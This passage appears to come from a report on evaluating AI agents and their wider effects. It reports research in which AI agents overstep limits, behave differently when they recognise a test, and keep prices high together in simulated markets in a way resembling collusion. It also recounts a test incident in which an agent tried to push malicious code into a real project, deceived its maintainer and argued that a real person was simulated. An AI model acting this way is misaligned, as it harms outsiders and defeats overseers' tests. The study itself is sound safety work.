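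Some evidence suggests that recent models behave differently when told they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a statement that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same statement had little effect on its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice did this work in a couple of days, calls it very tentative, and chose the prompt change most likely to have an effect.

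In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026), who work at OpenAI, compared how six models behave in tests and in real use. They looked at long tasks in which an agent comes across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six models did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was measuring. This is the reverse of the usual worry, which is that agents look better than they are when they know they are being tested.

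They then changed what the models were told. Stating only that the agent was being evaluated had no significant effect. Stating the correct objective or an incorrect one changed the success rate substantially, in opposite directions. *AI Safety Scores Measure the Exam, Not the Agent*, the consultancy SEIKOURI's article about the experiment, names GPT-6.1 Sol as one of the models and reports a swing of 74 percentage points.

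The refund agent, for example, may file the return when Davis is slow to confirm if its model treats the test as being about finishing tasks, but it will wait if the model treats the test as being about following the policy. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* describes a similar pattern in Qwen3-32B, an open model. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated a prompt as a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it treated the prompt as a test of its limits.

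This may also explain why peralice's added sentence had a large effect on Fable 5.2 when OpenAI's had almost none. The sentence from peralice said that the benchmark measured behaviour, which strongly hinted at the objective as well as revealing that there was a test.

Agents that recognise a test may behave better or worse than they would in real use, so developers cannot apply a standard correction to the results or treat them as a lower bound on misbehaviour. Developers can make tests more realistic, keep material about them out of training data, or suppress the model's representations of being tested, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations*, a survey of the problem, covers all three and argues that conclusions from tests are compromised without such measures. OpenAI has also begun to track the gap between tests and real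 use directly, but it can do this only for models already in use.

### A test that surprised its designers

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute ran a test in which agents mistreated real people. Its *Incident Report* describes a routine comparison of two cyber ranges, simulated networks where an agent tries to solve a security challenge, such as finding protected data. The institute ran seven models a total of 122 times. To measure their maximum capability, it gave them internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity.

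In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent went beyond the exercise and acted against real people or organisations on the live internet. The institute counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run out of 35. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and to deceive its maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

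The institute's report gives several causes:

- The agents pursued a difficult goal persistently, and deception emerged as a means of reaching it, although nobody had instructed them to deceive.
- Mistakes in the set-up of some runs led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within its limits. But agents also overstepped in some runs where they had everything they needed.
- Internet access was open, and the institute had no monitoring built to watch the runs as they happened.
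- Nobody had told the agents not to use the internet in this way, because such instructions had not seemed necessary for models with alignment training.

These causes lie in the scaffold and the task as much as in the model, as research on explaining agents from the outside would suggest. The institute adds that it saw a small number of events under very specific conditions, and that the models were not available to the public in that configuration. It could not say how likely the behaviour would be elsewhere, and it was not certain when, or whether, the agents had understood that their actions were real.

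The behaviour occurred in nine of 43 runs, so it was not rare, and the surprise cannot be explained by too few runs. The test measured whether agents could solve a challenge, and nobody was grading how they treated strangers. The institute discovered the problem only because its security team noticed unusual data leaving a testing system. The runs were also not fully independent, because one agent left public messages and material that later agents found and used. The 43 runs therefore give a less precise estimate of the rate than 43 independent runs would.

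Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four similar earlier cases, in which Claude models got into real systems during tests. An outside partner had told the models they had no internet access but had connected them to the internet by mistake. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases. That search had missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth, so Anthropic widened it to 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

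### Asking the model and watching it

UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) introduces a follow-up that the institute published in October. In it, Järviniemi and colleagues investigated why Mythos 5 had acted against a real person while describing that person as simulated.

The researchers replayed the most serious run from just before a harmful step, using simulated tools. Each replay began from a compacted summary of the run so far. They added up to 16 clarifications to the summary, all indicating that the person was real and had nothing to do with the exercise. In some replays they let the model continue, and in others they asked it about the situation.

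With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly that continuing would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But even with all 16, it continued in each of 25 replays. When the researchers added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25.

Six of the seven models the researchers compared often continued even in situations where they said, when asked, that continuing would cause harm. The result depends partly on the question, since the gap between answers and actions was clear in only three models when the researchers asked just whether the person was real. Still, Mythos 5 would have done well on a safety test made up only of questions, and its answers would have predicted the opposite of what it did.

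The researchers also collected 15 kinds of invalid argument that the models gave about whether the person was real. One was that a project with a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant must belong to a simulated developer, although many human developers keep such files. All of the invalid arguments favoured the conclusion that the person was simulated, which would have made the task permissible. Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of motivated reasoning and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its tasks. They say their evidence for this cause is indirect because they could not see how Anthropic had trained the model.

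To find out whether the incident was a one-off, they built 100 simulated security challenges and ran each of eight models two to five times on every challenge. The table shows the share of runs in which a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. For the other runs, it gives the main reason for not trying that appeared in the model's reasoning text. This classification is rough because many runs mixed several reasons.

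| Model | Runs | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
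| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both had a rate of zero, but the two results mean different things. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles as its reason for holding back, so its result may reflect a lack of ability. The rates for OpenAI's next two models in the table are higher. Opus 5.5 mostly gave the right reason. Even so, 300 independent clean runs would still leave an upper bound of 1% on the true rate, and these runs were not fully independent because they covered only 100 situations, three times each.

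Evaluation awareness also complicates the comparison. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while Anthropic's newer models did so much more often. The researchers therefore could not tell whether the newer models had better propensities or were better at recognising the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) notes that Anthropic and the institute disagree about this. In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% figure may overstate what it would do in a real exercise.

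Disregarding bad behaviour whenever a model says its surroundings are simulated would be a mistake, because Mythos 5 said the same of a real person. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite an OpenAI finding that models show signs of thinking they are in a simulation in 0.76% of OpenAI's internal deployment traffic, where the work is real. At that rate, a million runs a day would include 7,600 in which an agent might believe its actions had no consequences.

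### When a test stops a release

Developers often release a model and its worrying test results together, so it can be hard to see whether the results influence decisions. They clearly did in September 2026, when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

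Hsu and Arnesen found that OpenAI's tests can make agents look worse than they are in real use, so this result may have been a false alarm. That is a reason to investigate the result, but not to ignore it, because giving a deceptive agent access to real systems is much worse than delaying a product by weeks or months.

### Why test at all?

One could conclude that pre-release tests reassure people more than they inform them. Clean results are weak evidence that an agent has no rare failures, and they may be misleading about common ones if the agent recognises the test. Tests can also cause damage, as nearly happened in the July incident.

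But bad results are much more informative than clean ones, and they are easier to study and contain in a test than in real use. The institute had complete records of the agents' actions and reasoning, and stopped every run within an hour of the alarm. It could then replay the decisive moment hundreds of times with small changes. A company whose customers had encountered the same behaviour would probably have had fewer records and less control. The institute now requires testers to justify internet access and is adding monitoring that can block an action during a run.

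Tests are also useful for comparing two versions of an agent, provided that being tested affects the behaviour of both in the same way. If the shop adds a rule about confirmation and unauthorised returns fall from 5% of runs to 1%, the rule has probably helped, even if neither figure is accurate for real customers.

Finally, a developer can release an agent in stages before letting it do a million runs a day. After 10,000 clean test runs, it could release the agent for 100,000 monitored runs, in which the $3/n$ bound allows about 30 failures. If those are clean too, the bound for the next million runs is about 27 failures, compared with 300 from the test alone. The monitored runs are also real use, which removes most of the doubt about whether the test was realistic. Staged release works for wrong refunds, which a shop can find and reverse, but not for failures so serious that even one is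 unacceptable.

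## Direct and indirect effects on society

A monitored release can show a developer how an agent affects the people it deals with. It shows much less about how customers, rival shops and other agents respond, and those responses can matter more than the agent's own actions.

### Holding everyone else still

A direct effect comes from an agent's own action, and an indirect effect from how others respond to what agents do. To separate the two, imagine that a shop starts using an agent while everyone else carries on as before. Let $Y(a,r)$ be an outcome, such as the shop's monthly loss from wrong refunds. Here $a$ is 1 if the shop uses the agent and 0 if it does not, $r_0$ is how everyone else behaves without the agent, and $r_1$ is how they behave once they have responded to it. Then

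$$\underbrace{Y(1,r_1)-Y(0,r_0)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{Y(1,r_0)-Y(0,r_0)}_{\text{direct}}+\underbrace{Y(1,r_1)-Y(1,r_0)}_{\text{indirect}}.$$

Suppose the shop's staff used to grant 50 wrong refunds a month, at $54.04 each, and the agent grants 100. The direct effect is an extra loss of $2,702 a month. Customers then find a story that usually works on the agent and share it, leading to another 1,000 wrong refunds a month, which cost $54,040. This loss is an indirect effect, even though the agent grants all the refunds, because it happens only after customers change their behaviour.

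Nobody can observe $Y(1,r_0)$ for long, because people start responding as soon as they notice the agent. The closest approximation is the outcome in the first days after release.

Whether an effect is direct or indirect does not depend on intention or timing. A shop may want an indirect effect, such as deterring dishonest claims by advertising a strict agent, and an agent that deletes Mei Davis's account by mistake has a direct effect that nobody wanted. An indirect effect can happen within a second if a rival's pricing software responds to the agent. But if the agent wipes the record of Davis's warranty, she may not suffer from this direct effect until her chair breaks two years later.

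### Three other ways to sort effects

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected to the usual division of AI risks into misuse, where someone uses a system unethically, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Both labels direct attention to the last step before the harm. They added a further category, structural risk, which covers how a technology changes the situation in which people make decisions and how that situation shapes the technology. On one much-debated account, Europe's railways contributed to the First World War without being misused or malfunctioning, because their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all.

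A direct effect can have a structural cause. In 2018, an Uber self-driving car struck and killed a pedestrian. The car had detected the victim in time to brake, although commentators first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad next to its competitors. The death was a direct effect of the car's actions, but commercial pressure was part of the cause. The structural view includes such causes, which come before the agent acts and which the distinction between direct and indirect effects leaves out.

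The term "structural" is less helpful for assigning blame. In a comment on the blog post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, Rohin Shah observes that it suggests no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. That implication hardly fits a case in which engineers turned off a brake.

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) sorts evaluations by what they examine. The capability layer covers the system and its outputs, the human-interaction layer covers the people who use it, and the systemic layer covers society, the economy and the natural environment. For false information, a capability test measures how often a system's answers are wrong, and an experiment with users shows whether they believe those answers. A study of society is needed to find out whether people lose trust in the news media.

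This scheme gives more attention than the others to effects on users, such as overreliance on a system. It also covers harms that are too small to detect in one conversation but add up across a population. Systemic effects can also be direct. If a billion agent runs use a great deal of electricity, that effect is systemic, but it doesn't depend on how anyone responds to the agents. When Weidinger and colleagues collected the available evaluations in October 2023, most were at the capability layer and few examined users or society. Donta, Saleh and colleagues (2026), in *Socio-technical aspects of Agentic AI*, found a similar gap in recent surveys of agents, which rarely connect social effects to technical design.

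*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) examines what harms to expect as systems need fewer instructions and less human approval. It uses "directness of impact" to mean acting without a human in the loop, which is different from having a direct effect. Some of these harms are systemic and delayed, and can come from decisions that each seem trivial. The paper's example is a single rent-setting algorithm that may have contributed significantly to higher rents across the United States.

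The distinctive concern is who holds power. Separate organisations may each hand more decisions to agents because it benefits them, and none may think the risk is large enough to worry about, until people collectively have little control left. Alternatively, power may concentrate in the few who build and run the systems. The scheme groups systemic harms with delayed ones, which is a weakness because a market full of fast agents could change in minutes.

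Knowing how indirect effects could arise makes them easier to anticipate. They can arise in at least four ways: many copies of a model make the same choice, agents respond to one another, people and firms adapt, or a practice or institution weakens.

### The same choice a million times

A language model may give one scientist a good research idea, but it may give thousands of scientists similar ideas. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Evans (2026) had 6,749 scientists judge ideas that models had generated from the scientists' own papers. Models without reasoning training produced a "hivemind" of similar ideas, while reasoning models explored more widely. No model spontaneously proposed that an effect might not exist, which human scientists do more freely.

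Evans also analysed 39 million papers from 2010 to 2025 and found that the range of ideas narrowed after the release of ChatGPT. The timing alone does not show that language models were the cause. The results for reasoning models suggest that newer systems might narrow research less. If models contributed, the effect was indirect, because it depended on scientists adopting the models' suggestions.

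Copies of one model can also fail together. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the risks of large networks of agents. Suppose that 1,000 shops each use an agent with a 1% chance per day of falling for a fraud. If the agents fail independently, about ten shops lose money on a typical day. If they are all copies of one model with the same weakness, all 1,000 shops lose money on about one day in 100, and none do on the other days. The average is the same, but a payment company that can handle ten failures a day may be unable to handle 1,000 at once.

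The definition is harder to apply to an agent that is harmless until millions of people use it. For example, an agent might write a polite complaint whenever its owner's parcel is late. Each complaint would take a retailer five minutes to handle. A million a day would take more than 10,000 employees a full working day, and customers with urgent problems would have to wait. That delay is a direct effect of all the agents together, although no single agent adds noticeably to it. If the retailer then closes its complaints desk, that is an indirect effect. Researchers therefore have to specify whether a claim about effects concerns one agent or the whole population of agents.

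### Agents that respond to agents

Hammond and colleagues distinguish three ways groups of agents can go wrong. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to work together. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In collusion, agents cooperate where society wants them to compete.

The clearest documented case of collusion, or something very like it, is in pricing. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested two LLM agents that competed as sellers for 300 rounds. In each round, each agent received its costs, up to 100 rounds of past prices, its own sales and profits, and the plans it had written in the previous round. The agents' instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not suggest cooperating. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

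If each unit costs 1 to supply and the sellers charge $p_1$ and $p_2$, seller $i$ sells

$$q_i=100\cdot\frac{e^{(2-p_i)/0.25}}{1+e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}+e^{(2-p_2)/0.25}}.$$

The formula determines what each seller, A or B, earns per round:

| Prices | Profit of A | Profit of B |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47, the competitive level | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| Both charge 1.92, the level a monopolist would choose | 33.7 | 33.7 |
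| A cuts its price to 1.66 while B stays at 1.92 | 41.2 | 20.1 |

At the competitive level, neither seller can gain by changing its price if the other keeps its price the same. When both charge 1.92, A can earn about 7 more in one round by undercutting B. But if B retaliates and both end up at the competitive level, A earns about 11 less in every later round than if it had kept charging 1.92. A seller that expects retaliation therefore has a reason to keep its price high.

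The agents, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, consistently set prices above the competitive level. Seemingly harmless wording in the prompt had a large effect. Agents whose prompt repeatedly stressed profit set substantially higher prices than agents whose prompt mentioned that lower prices usually sell more, and they earned close to monopoly profits. Fish and colleagues also reset runs to an earlier round and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set higher prices, so concern about price wars partly caused the high prices. The main results also held for GPT-5.2, a much newer model.

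Agents can coordinate on more than prices. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that chose how much of several products to supply divided the market between them.

Each price directly affects the customer who pays it. The amount by which it exceeds the competitive price is an indirect effect, because it depends on how each agent responds, or expects the other to respond. Structural risk describes this effect better than misuse or accident, since nobody misused the agents and they pursued profit as instructed. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe structural problems as ones that would persist even if a single actor behaved differently. That description fits only partly here, because if one of the two sellers switched to an agent that always charged 1.47, the other's best response would be to charge 1.47 as well. The problem is still structural in that the switch would cost the first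 seller a third of its profit.

How LLM pricing agents are set up can affect whether prices stay high. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) examines sellers of identical products in a market where the cheapest seller gets every customer. Most conventional pricing algorithms end up charging close to cost in this market. LLM agents that saw the full price history and set a new price each round kept prices high when they faced each other. Agents that received a summary of the history and revised a range of possible prices every 25 rounds moved towards the competitive level.

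The scaffold can therefore determine whether customers gain or lose, and Bichler and colleagues conclude that auditors need to examine more than the model and its prompt. They avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning. All these results come from simulated markets, so they do not show how common the effect is in real ones. However, Fish and colleagues note that Delta and Virgin Atlantic have recently adopted generative AI pricing tools.

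### More ideas than laboratories can test

People and firms also adapt when AI makes some tasks easier. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported saving nearly seven hours a week on average, a direct benefit. The scientists put most of that time back into research and reported more insights from across fields, which are indirect benefits. But they also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, substantial time spent checking AI output and a shift towards safer questions.

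The backlog has a simple explanation. A laboratory that can test ten ideas a month, and gets ten, has no queue. If AI raises the supply to fifteen, the laboratory still tests ten, and the queue grows by five a month. Even without a queue, the slow stages limit the gain. If AI makes a share $s$ of a project $k$ times as fast, the project takes

$$(1-s)+\frac{s}{k}$$

of its former time. With $s=0.6$ and $k=10$, that is 46%, so making most of the work ten times as fast makes the whole project only about twice as fast.

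In *Science at the Frontier* (2026), Liao, Shan and Chatterji studied academics enrolled in a ChatGPT plan, and 98% of survey respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. Discovery could speed up while the backlog of untested ideas grows. Codreanu and colleagues expect the effect to depend on investment in removing the new bottlenecks, a response that nobody can predict by studying the AI alone. Both studies rely partly on scientists' own impressions, and they cover chatbots as well as agents.

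### The progress bars of decomp.dev

Decompilation means rebuilding readable source code from a finished program. For a moderately sized video game, the work used to take a group of volunteers years. The website decomp.dev tracked their projects with progress bars, so that they could see every fraction of a percent they completed. On 15 October 2026, its administrator, known as Encounter, announced that the site was closing because AI had broken "the community aspect of decompilation", as Koebler (2026) reported in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*. Encounter's account implies the following chain of events:

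1. New models such as GPT-6 Astra became much better at decompiling games.
2. Some people copied volunteers' unfinished public code and completed it with AI, contributing little to the original projects. Others rushed out barely working versions of games for new platforms.
3. The progress bars, which had rewarded patient work, became a contest to push up a number by spending tokens.
4. Encounter, a lone hobbyist, could not enforce standards across hundreds of projects and gave up the public index.

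The direct effect was mostly beneficial because people could decompile games much faster. VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026) reports that Encounter does not regard AI itself as the main problem and accepts that it can help a great deal when people use it properly. But the volunteers also wanted to understand how the games worked. Since someone can produce a playable version without understanding its code, the practice lost part of its value even as its visible output increased.

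Kicevski (2026), in *decomp.dev Disables Its Public Index as AI-Assisted Ports Strain the Community*, explains that decomp.dev stopped accepting new projects but still tracks existing ones on their own pages, so "closing" is a slight exaggeration. McClure (2026), in *The game reverse engineering community is the latest casualty of AI*, reports that some decompilation communities have given up altogether. The explanation for this comes mainly from one administrator, who saw the damage first-hand but did not measure it.

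### What a test of one agent leaves out

Before their market experiment, Fish and colleagues tested several models as the only seller in a market and chose GPT-4 because it did best. That was a reasonable test of whether a model could set prices, but it could not have shown how two such agents would keep prices high, because there was no rival to respond.

Adding a rival solves only part of the problem. Hammond and colleagues recommend testing agents in groups and checking how well the results match real use, but a tester also needs to know how people will respond. The customers in a test of the refund agent have not yet learned which stories work on it. A decompilation benchmark could have shown that agents could do the volunteers' work, but not that outsiders would use agents to take over unfinished projects or that the administrator would respond by disabling the index.

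A test of one agent can still show where an indirect effect might begin. If a shop finds that its agent grants refunds ten times as often for a certain story as for the plain truth, it can guess that customers will share the story. Chan and colleagues argue that a potential harm found in a small study or simulation is a reason to investigate further, but that finding none does not show that the system is safe.

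Indirect benefits are just as easy to miss. If shoppers had agents that read the small print for them, shops would gain less by hiding charges there and might stop doing it. A test of such an agent would show only how well it reads the small print, not how shops would respond.

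## Forecasting the effects of agents

People have four main ways to forecast how customers, firms and students will respond to agents, apart from simulating a population. They can score jobs by how many of their tasks an LLM could speed up, collect probabilities from forecasters, write scenarios, or question a panel of experts in several rounds. Employment is the best area for checking these forecasts, because economists scored occupations early and payroll records show what happened afterwards.

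### Scoring jobs by their tasks

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, estimated how much of American work LLMs could affect. They started from O\*NET, a US database that lists 19,265 tasks across 1,016 occupations. Human raters and GPT-4 separately sorted the work into three classes:

- E0: an LLM would save little or no time, or would lower the quality.
- E1: an LLM in a chat window could at least halve the time at the same quality.
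- E2: the LLM alone could not do this, but software built on it could.

If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the shares of an occupation's tasks in E1 and E2, its exposure is

$$s_1+w\,s_2,\qquad w=0,\ \tfrac12\ \text{or}\ 1.$$

Suppose a refund clerk has ten equally important tasks, two in E1 and four in E2. The clerk's job is 20%, 40% or 60% exposed, depending on whether the E2 tasks, which require software that may not exist yet, have a weight of 0, 0.5 or 1.

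With E2 tasks given half weight, 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% were in occupations with at least half exposed. The 19% falls to 3% if E2 tasks don't count and rises to 49% if they count in full. Most of the estimate therefore depended on software that had not yet been built, and agents are software of that kind.

These scores do not predict job losses. Eloundou and colleagues gave no timeline, and they counted a task as exposed whether the LLM would help the worker or replace them. If an agent halves the time a refund takes, the shop may employ fewer clerks or give its clerks other work, and the score is the same in both cases.

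The scores can also misrepresent what a job involves. The raters knew LLMs well but did not come from a wide range of occupations, and a list of tasks may leave out skills that a job depends on. Because the scores barely reflected how much each task matters, barbers received fairly high exposure scores.

### Fewer jobs for beginners

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) compared occupations more and less exposed to AI, using payroll records from ADP, the largest US provider of payroll software. The paper's first version reported a 13% relative decline in employment for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, after controlling for changes that affected whole firms.

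The gap has since grown from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026 on the same measure, according to *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). The paper reports no widespread displacement across the economy and no comparable gap for experienced workers.

The 19% does not mean that a fifth of young workers in exposed occupations lost their jobs. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment at these ages fell about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew about 10% in the less exposed ones, so

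$$1-\frac{0.89}{1.10}\approx 0.19 .$$

About half of the gap came from growth elsewhere. The rest came mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, rather than from more of them leaving or being dismissed.

Exposure scores helped to find the gap, but nobody could have used them to predict its size. Nor could anyone have predicted the difference between age groups from them, because a 23-year-old and a 45-year-old in the same occupation have the same score. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the declines where people use AI mostly to automate tasks and where the work relies on codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and written procedures. For example, a new refund clerk mostly knows the shop's written policy, which an agent also has in its prompt, while a clerk with ten years' experience may also know which supplier's chairs tend to break.

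The researchers call their results descriptive and say they can't yet tell how much of the gap AI caused. Several other explanations seem insufficient, because the gap remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations, or allow for remote work and exposure to higher interest rates, and it kept widening well after rates peaked. But the gap shrinks when they account for education, and some of the divergence began before generative AI was in wide use. The gap is also larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys.

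### The Danish evidence

Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, took a different approach. They surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations in Denmark, asked whether they used AI chatbots, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They then compared how earnings changed for users and for similar non-users:

$$\left(\bar Y_{\text{users}}^{\text{after}}-\bar Y_{\text{users}}^{\text{before}}\right)-\left(\bar Y_{\text{non-users}}^{\text{after}}-\bar Y_{\text{non-users}}^{\text{before}}\right).$$

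This difference was close to zero. Data up to June 2024 ruled out average effects above 1% on earnings or hours. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), a later version that extended the data to December 2024, ruled out effects above 2%.

The result for pay is unsurprising given what the workers reported. Users saved 2.8% of their working hours on average, and only 3% to 7% of their productivity gains reached their pay. Even at 7%, earnings would rise by only about 0.2% ($0.028\times 0.07$), too little for anyone to notice. But some workers took on new tasks, such as checking AI output, and users were more likely than non-users to move to another occupation.

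The American and Danish studies appear to conflict, but they measured different things:

| | Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Humlum and Vestergaard |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Young workers in more and less exposed occupations | Users and non-users, and workplaces with and without chatbot initiatives, all in exposed occupations |
| Latest data | June 2026 | December 2024 |
| Main outcome | Number of people employed | Earnings and hours, plus hiring at workplaces |
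| Result | A 19% gap at ages 22 to 25 | Average effects above 2% ruled out |
| What could mislead | Anything else that hurts exposed occupations | Effects that reach users and non-users alike |

A study of pay can easily miss a fall in hiring, because a graduate who never gets a job as a clerk is not in the sample of clerks. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because Humlum and Vestergaard also looked at hiring. They found the same decline in early-career employment in exposed Danish occupations, but it was no larger at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that did not.

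Something other than AI may have caused the Danish decline, or AI may have affected workplaces both with and without chatbots. A firm without chatbots may stop hiring trainees because it expects to need fewer of them soon, or because it has lost orders to a competitor that uses AI. Comparing adopters with non-adopters misses any part of these indirect effects that both groups share.

The Danish data also end before the much stronger agents of 2025 and 2026 appeared, so they cannot rule out a later effect. However, the American gap had already reached 15% by July 2025, and those agents cannot have caused the part that opened before they existed. If the Danish findings also apply to the United States, firms' own use of AI probably caused less of that early gap than the exposure scores suggest.

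Chen, Kane and colleagues (2025), in *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings*, found that earnings in occupations with high exposure scores rose after the release of ChatGPT. This could be consistent with fewer jobs for beginners. If a team has eight clerks earning $50,000 and two beginners earning $30,000, and the employer does not replace a beginner who leaves, average pay rises from $46,000 to about $47,800 without anyone getting a raise.

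### The fall in computer science enrolment

Students choose a subject years before they look for work in it, so enrolment could show an indirect effect of agents before employment does. According to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026), enrolment in US computer and information science programmes fell by 12.4% at four-year institutions, 12.3% at two-year institutions and 10.4% at graduate level between fall 2025 and fall 2026. Total enrolment rose by 0.2%, so a general shortage of students can't explain the fall. Health programmes grew by 6.2% at four-year institutions.

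These measurements are preliminary. The Center's summary gives no cause, and the link to AI comes from the press. The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master's Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) names "AI-driven uncertainty in tech fields" as one influence on this year's enrolment, along with affordability and limits on federal graduate loans. ABC News' *AI boom means everyone wants to dabble in computer science* (2026) mentions the decline alongside slower hiring of entry-level developers, but the fact that the two happened together does not show why students made their choices.

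*As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills* (Hollingsworth and Forster, 2026) reports a jobless rate of about 7.1% among recent graduates in computer science and computer engineering. It attributes this partly to a less novel cause, the huge numbers who enrolled during the coding boom. Job postings for software developers on Indeed peaked in early 2022, before ChatGPT was released. At the University of Tennessee in Knoxville, the number of computer science undergraduates rose from 291 in 2015 to 672 in 2024, then fell to 555 in 2025, still nearly twice the 2015 figure (MarketWatch, 2026).

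Some of the national fall would therefore probably have happened without AI. To find out how much, researchers would have to ask students why they chose another subject, or compare students who had heard different things about AI and jobs.

### How to score a probability

Exposure scores are hard to mark right or wrong because they don't include a date or an outcome. A probability forecast has both. The forecaster receives a question with a definite answer, such as whether computer science enrolment will fall again in 2027, and gives a probability $p$. When the answer is known, the Brier score is

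$$(p-o)^2,$$

where $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Giving 10% to something that happens costs 0.81, while giving it 60% costs 0.16. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

The squared error rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes that the probability is $q$ but states $p$, the score they should expect is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q).$$

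The first term is zero only if they state what they believe. The second comes from the event's uncertainty, and no choice of $p$ can remove it.

The score on a single forecast is little evidence of a forecaster's skill, because events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) makes ten forecasts, two in each of five categories ranging from playing games to mathematics. In each category, it gives AI about an 80% chance of completing an easier task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of completing a harder one. If four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones were completed, the average score would be 0.16. If all ten were, it would be 0.34, which is worse than answering 50% every time. But one strong new model could complete several of the tasks, so these ten forecasts are weaker evidence of skill than ten unrelated ones would be.

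Simple hit rates are harder to interpret. The State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own predictions, made 69 of them from 2018 to 2025. It counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. Because the predictions came without probabilities, readers can't tell whether the 48% hit rate reflects poor judgement or a preference for bold predictions.

### Who was wrong about AI, and by how much

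In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened and reports that nearly everyone had expected slower progress. The general public and superforecasters, people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events, were furthest off. AI experts did better but also underestimated progress. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected within six months took between six and eighteen.

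| What was forecast, and by whom | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 (Todd) | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score at the end of 2026 (Todd) | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
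| AI solves an unsolved mathematical problem such as a Millennium problem (median of AI researchers) | About 2054 | September 2026 |

The last forecast was wrong by about 28 years, although it came from more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences. Todd had given such a result only a 7% chance by December 2027, for a Brier score of 0.86. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for frontier AI revenue at the end of 2026, by contrast, may have been too high.

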